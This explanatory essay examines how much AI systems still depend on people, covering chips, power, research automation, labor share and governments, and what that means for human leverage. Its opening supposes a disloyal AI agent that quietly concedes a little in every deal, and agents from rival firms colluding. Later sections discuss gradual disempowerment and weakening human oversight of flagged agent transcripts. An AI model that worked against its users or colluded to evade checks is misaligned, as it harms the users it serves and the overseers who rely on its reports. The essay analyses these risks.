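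All of this depends on the agent being loyal to its user. The agents in Project Deal mostly did what their users asked, even when the request was odd. One bargained throughout as a weary cowboy. Another spent $3 of its user's money on the ping-pong balls because she had told it to buy itself a present. Nobody gave these agents a reason to work against their users, but a future agent might have goals of its own, or might be a copy of the other side's agent and share its goals.

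People would find it hard to catch a disloyal agent that gave up a little in every deal. They might notice an AI trying to get them to sign away everything they owned, but the employees in Project Deal did not seem to notice a difference of 12 or 13%. Anthropic could measure that difference because it ran the same market several times with different agents. People could do something similar by asking agents from rival companies to check important deals, provided the agents didn't collude. Their bargaining power would then depend partly on whether the agents they hired were aligned, even if they didn't need the goodwill of the other side's agents.

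The valley's owners faced a threat of seizure that even a perfectly loyal agent could not have offset. In the experiments with AI agents, neither side faced such a threat, because either could always refuse a deal and keep what it had.

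## How much AI still depends on people in 2026

The AI agents in these experiments ran on chips that people had made and electricity that people supplied, as every AI system still does in late 2026. If everyone stopped working, the power plants would fail and the agents would stop, probably within weeks. That dependence gives people leverage for as long as it lasts. AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does, but these don't show what AI could do without people.

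### What the AI companies measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

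*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI development. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached level 5.

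Claude was therefore grading its own contribution. A stepped scale can also exaggerate change, because many tasks that fell just short of "led" in February could have reached it at the same time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how well the company's agents perform tasks that researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users. The task lengths are also estimates, and researchers may avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to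 fail.

These rates are less impressive for a whole project than for one task. If a project needs ten tasks in a row and an agent has a 46% chance at each, it will complete all ten in about one of every 2,400 attempts at the project. If it can tell when it has failed a task and try again, it will finish the project after about 22 task attempts on average, as long as each retry has the same chance of success. How much agents need people therefore depends heavily on whether the agents can tell when they have failed.

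*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the internal data to challenge forecasts based on benchmarks. The task length extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times what OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability in real work, and 41 times what Google's agents do. This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how much agents can currently do alone. It is weaker evidence of how long the gap will last, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

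### Why automation is not independence

In the bargaining models, AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. The share of tasks it performs can be far above or below this fraction. If a project has ten essential steps and AI does nine, but only people can do the tenth, AI can produce nothing alone and its independence is 0. If people do nine of the steps only because they are slightly better at them, AI could take over those steps with little loss, and its independence might be 0.9.

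Some of the remaining human steps seem hard to skip. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But agents are getting better at deciding what to do next. In an experiment using difficult moments from real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched human judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

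The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

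Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would fall to 1.2, a loss of 40%. That loss measures how much Anthropic's researchers depend on AI. To measure how independent AI is of the researchers, someone would have to remove them and see how much the pace fell.

A company could try this by giving its agents a month's computing power, with no help from staff, and comparing the result with an ordinary month. If the agents improved a model by 2 points when the usual gain was 5, they would score 0.4 for independence in that work. The score might change over a year if the agents drifted off course or learned to manage alone. Even a score of 1 would show independence only in research, because people would still be running the power plant. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, finds existing evidence insufficient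 to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

### Chips, power and repairs

AI depends on people most clearly for its physical supplies. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that goes with them. Packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, has been another bottleneck. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and expected to double it again in 2025, but its chief executive said this would still not be enough.

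New electricity supply is also slow to come online. American power plants completed in 2023 had typically waited about five years between requesting a grid connection and starting up, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. But this delay doesn't necessarily give workers leverage, because part of it comes from paperwork and engineering studies that AI could speed up, and part from shortages of equipment such as transformers. People's work matters most in physical tasks such as laying cables and fixing pumps.

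Robots can't yet do most of that. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which brought the world total to nearly 4.7 million. Most of them repeat a set task in a fixed place. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with a global workforce of about 3.5 billion people. Even in chip factories, where machines carry the silicon from tool to tool, engineers install and repair the tools.

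How quickly a refusal would hurt depends on what people refuse to do. Cutting the power stops a data center almost at once unless it has its own supply. If chip factories closed, the chips already in use would keep working for years. Refusing to do maintenance would take effect somewhere in between. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene in a major way only three times. Someone would still have to replace broken parts eventually, but agents facing a slow decline would have time to look for substitutes, including other people willing to do the work.

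Most people have no direct control over any of this. The managers of a few companies do, and so do the governments that license their exports. Voters in the Netherlands and Taiwan, who together have about half a percent of the world's population, could in principle bargain for everyone, but they could also bargain for themselves. The companies earn more as AI expands. People who can offer only labor that others also offer would undercut one another, like Mohseni's competing suppliers.

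### Pay and employment

Labor's share of income is the usual measure of how much the wider economy rewards work, but it greatly understates how much the economy needs it. Economists often approximate output like this:

output = labor^0.6 × capital^0.4

Suppose workers in a competitive market receive 60% of income. If a tenth of the work disappeared, output would fall by only 6%. If half disappeared, it would fall by 34%, and if all of it did, there would be no output. Workers together could therefore demand far more than they are paid, but each one is easy to do without. With AI, labor's share could stay high for a while even after workers had lost this collective bargaining power, if firms had not yet used machines that could already replace them.

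One long-run estimate puts labor's share of income in the United States at around 60% for more than a century. But the official measure for businesses outside farming fell from over 60% in 2000 to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall came before 2012, too early for recent AI to have caused it. Economists have blamed foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. They also disagree about how to count the income of people who own the business they work in.

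The evidence on jobs is also disputed. In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. They found that these workers' employment had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. The Budget Lab at Yale found the same year that the overall mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. Both findings can be true if AI first reduces the hiring of beginners. But the fall in young workers' employment may also reflect higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. These studies cover a period when AI mostly answered questions, so they are weak evidence about agents that can finish a day's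 work.

### Governments and markets that no longer need people

People's leverage can shrink even if no AI tries to reduce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

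A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their subjects. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even autocrats need most people to go along with them.

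Governments could come to depend much less on workers for tax revenue. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, and corporate taxes about 11%. Suppose a government gets $70 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on work. A strike that halves earnings would cost it $35. If AI companies came to pay nearly all the tax and work brought in only $5, the same strike would cost it $2.50.

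Governments have also needed people to use force for them. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government. The security forces held back, and the regime collapsed within weeks. A government with automated police would not have to worry whether its officers would obey.

In this account, ordinary competition is enough to drive the change. A company that has people check its agents' decisions will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employing people also brings minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules, which mostly don't apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Companies that profit can then spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, so people can't count on politics to undo the economic effects. Kulveit and colleagues think people might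 at first stay rich while losing influence, and that AI could later outbid some of them for necessities.

Even if governments need people, the hardest claim to establish is that they serve people for that reason. Slaveholders needed slaves but did not serve their interests. Where being needed did improve people's position, they had usually also organized, and often fought.

### Votes, laws and loyal agents

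The most common reply is that voting and law don't depend on people being useful. Retired people keep their votes and pensions, and a democracy that taxes AI could support everyone else in the same way. Norway offers some evidence. Oil has supplied a large part of its government's revenue for decades, but Norwegians have remained free and put much of the money into a public fund worth more than $1.5 trillion. They already had a strong democracy when companies found the oil in 1969. Several countries that were autocracies when their oil money arrived have stayed that way. This suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes, and that it helps to have them before that need fades. But Norway still needs Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and nurses, so its experience tests only the argument about taxes.

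Law can also keep people necessary by requiring a human signature on important decisions or human crews in power stations. Such rules put a country at a disadvantage if other countries don't have them. They also need to be enforced, and when the Cherokee won in the US Supreme Court, nobody enforced the ruling.

Another reply is that people with loyal AI agents would see the danger coming and could organize against it more easily than any earlier generation. Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough for individual systems to follow their designers' intentions. An agent that is loyal to a company can still help the company replace its workers.

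*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a real weakness, because people who lost their incomes could vote for a halt or sabotage data centers, and companies would lose customers. Within the industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers in September 2026 to slow the pace at which they improve their models. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was finding at the time that his own company had roughly doubled its pace.

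### Signs that leverage is falling or holding

Testing what AI can do without people would be more informative than counting more automated tasks. The table lists some observations that would help.

| What to watch | Leverage is falling if | Leverage is holding if |
|---|---|---|
| AI research while staff are away | Progress barely slows | Progress nearly stops |
| Chip factories and power grids | Robots repair and extend them without human crews | Work still waits for technicians |
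| Labor's share of income | It falls fastest where firms use the most AI, and pay falls too | It is steady, or falls equally where firms use little AI |
| Government revenue | Most comes from a few AI companies | Most comes from people's work and spending |
| Police and armies | Machines can carry out an unpopular order alone | The order needs many people's consent |
| Shutting systems down | Nobody dares, because too much would fail | People do it at times and cope |

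Average pay would be a poor early warning that people are losing bargaining power, because in Korinek and Suh's simulations it can rise until shortly before it collapses. Robots that maintain a chip factory would be a much stronger sign, since they would weaken the human leverage that is hardest for software to remove.

The last row concerns people's need for AI. A hospital that can't work without its agents can't credibly threaten to switch them off, however much the agents need electricity. Oversight may weaken in a similar way. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. The company can still turn everything off, but its staff can examine and refuse only a tiny part of what the agents do.

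The number of people AI needs also matters. If a million technicians could keep the chips and the power running, everyone else would have leverage only through those technicians, or through laws they obeyed.
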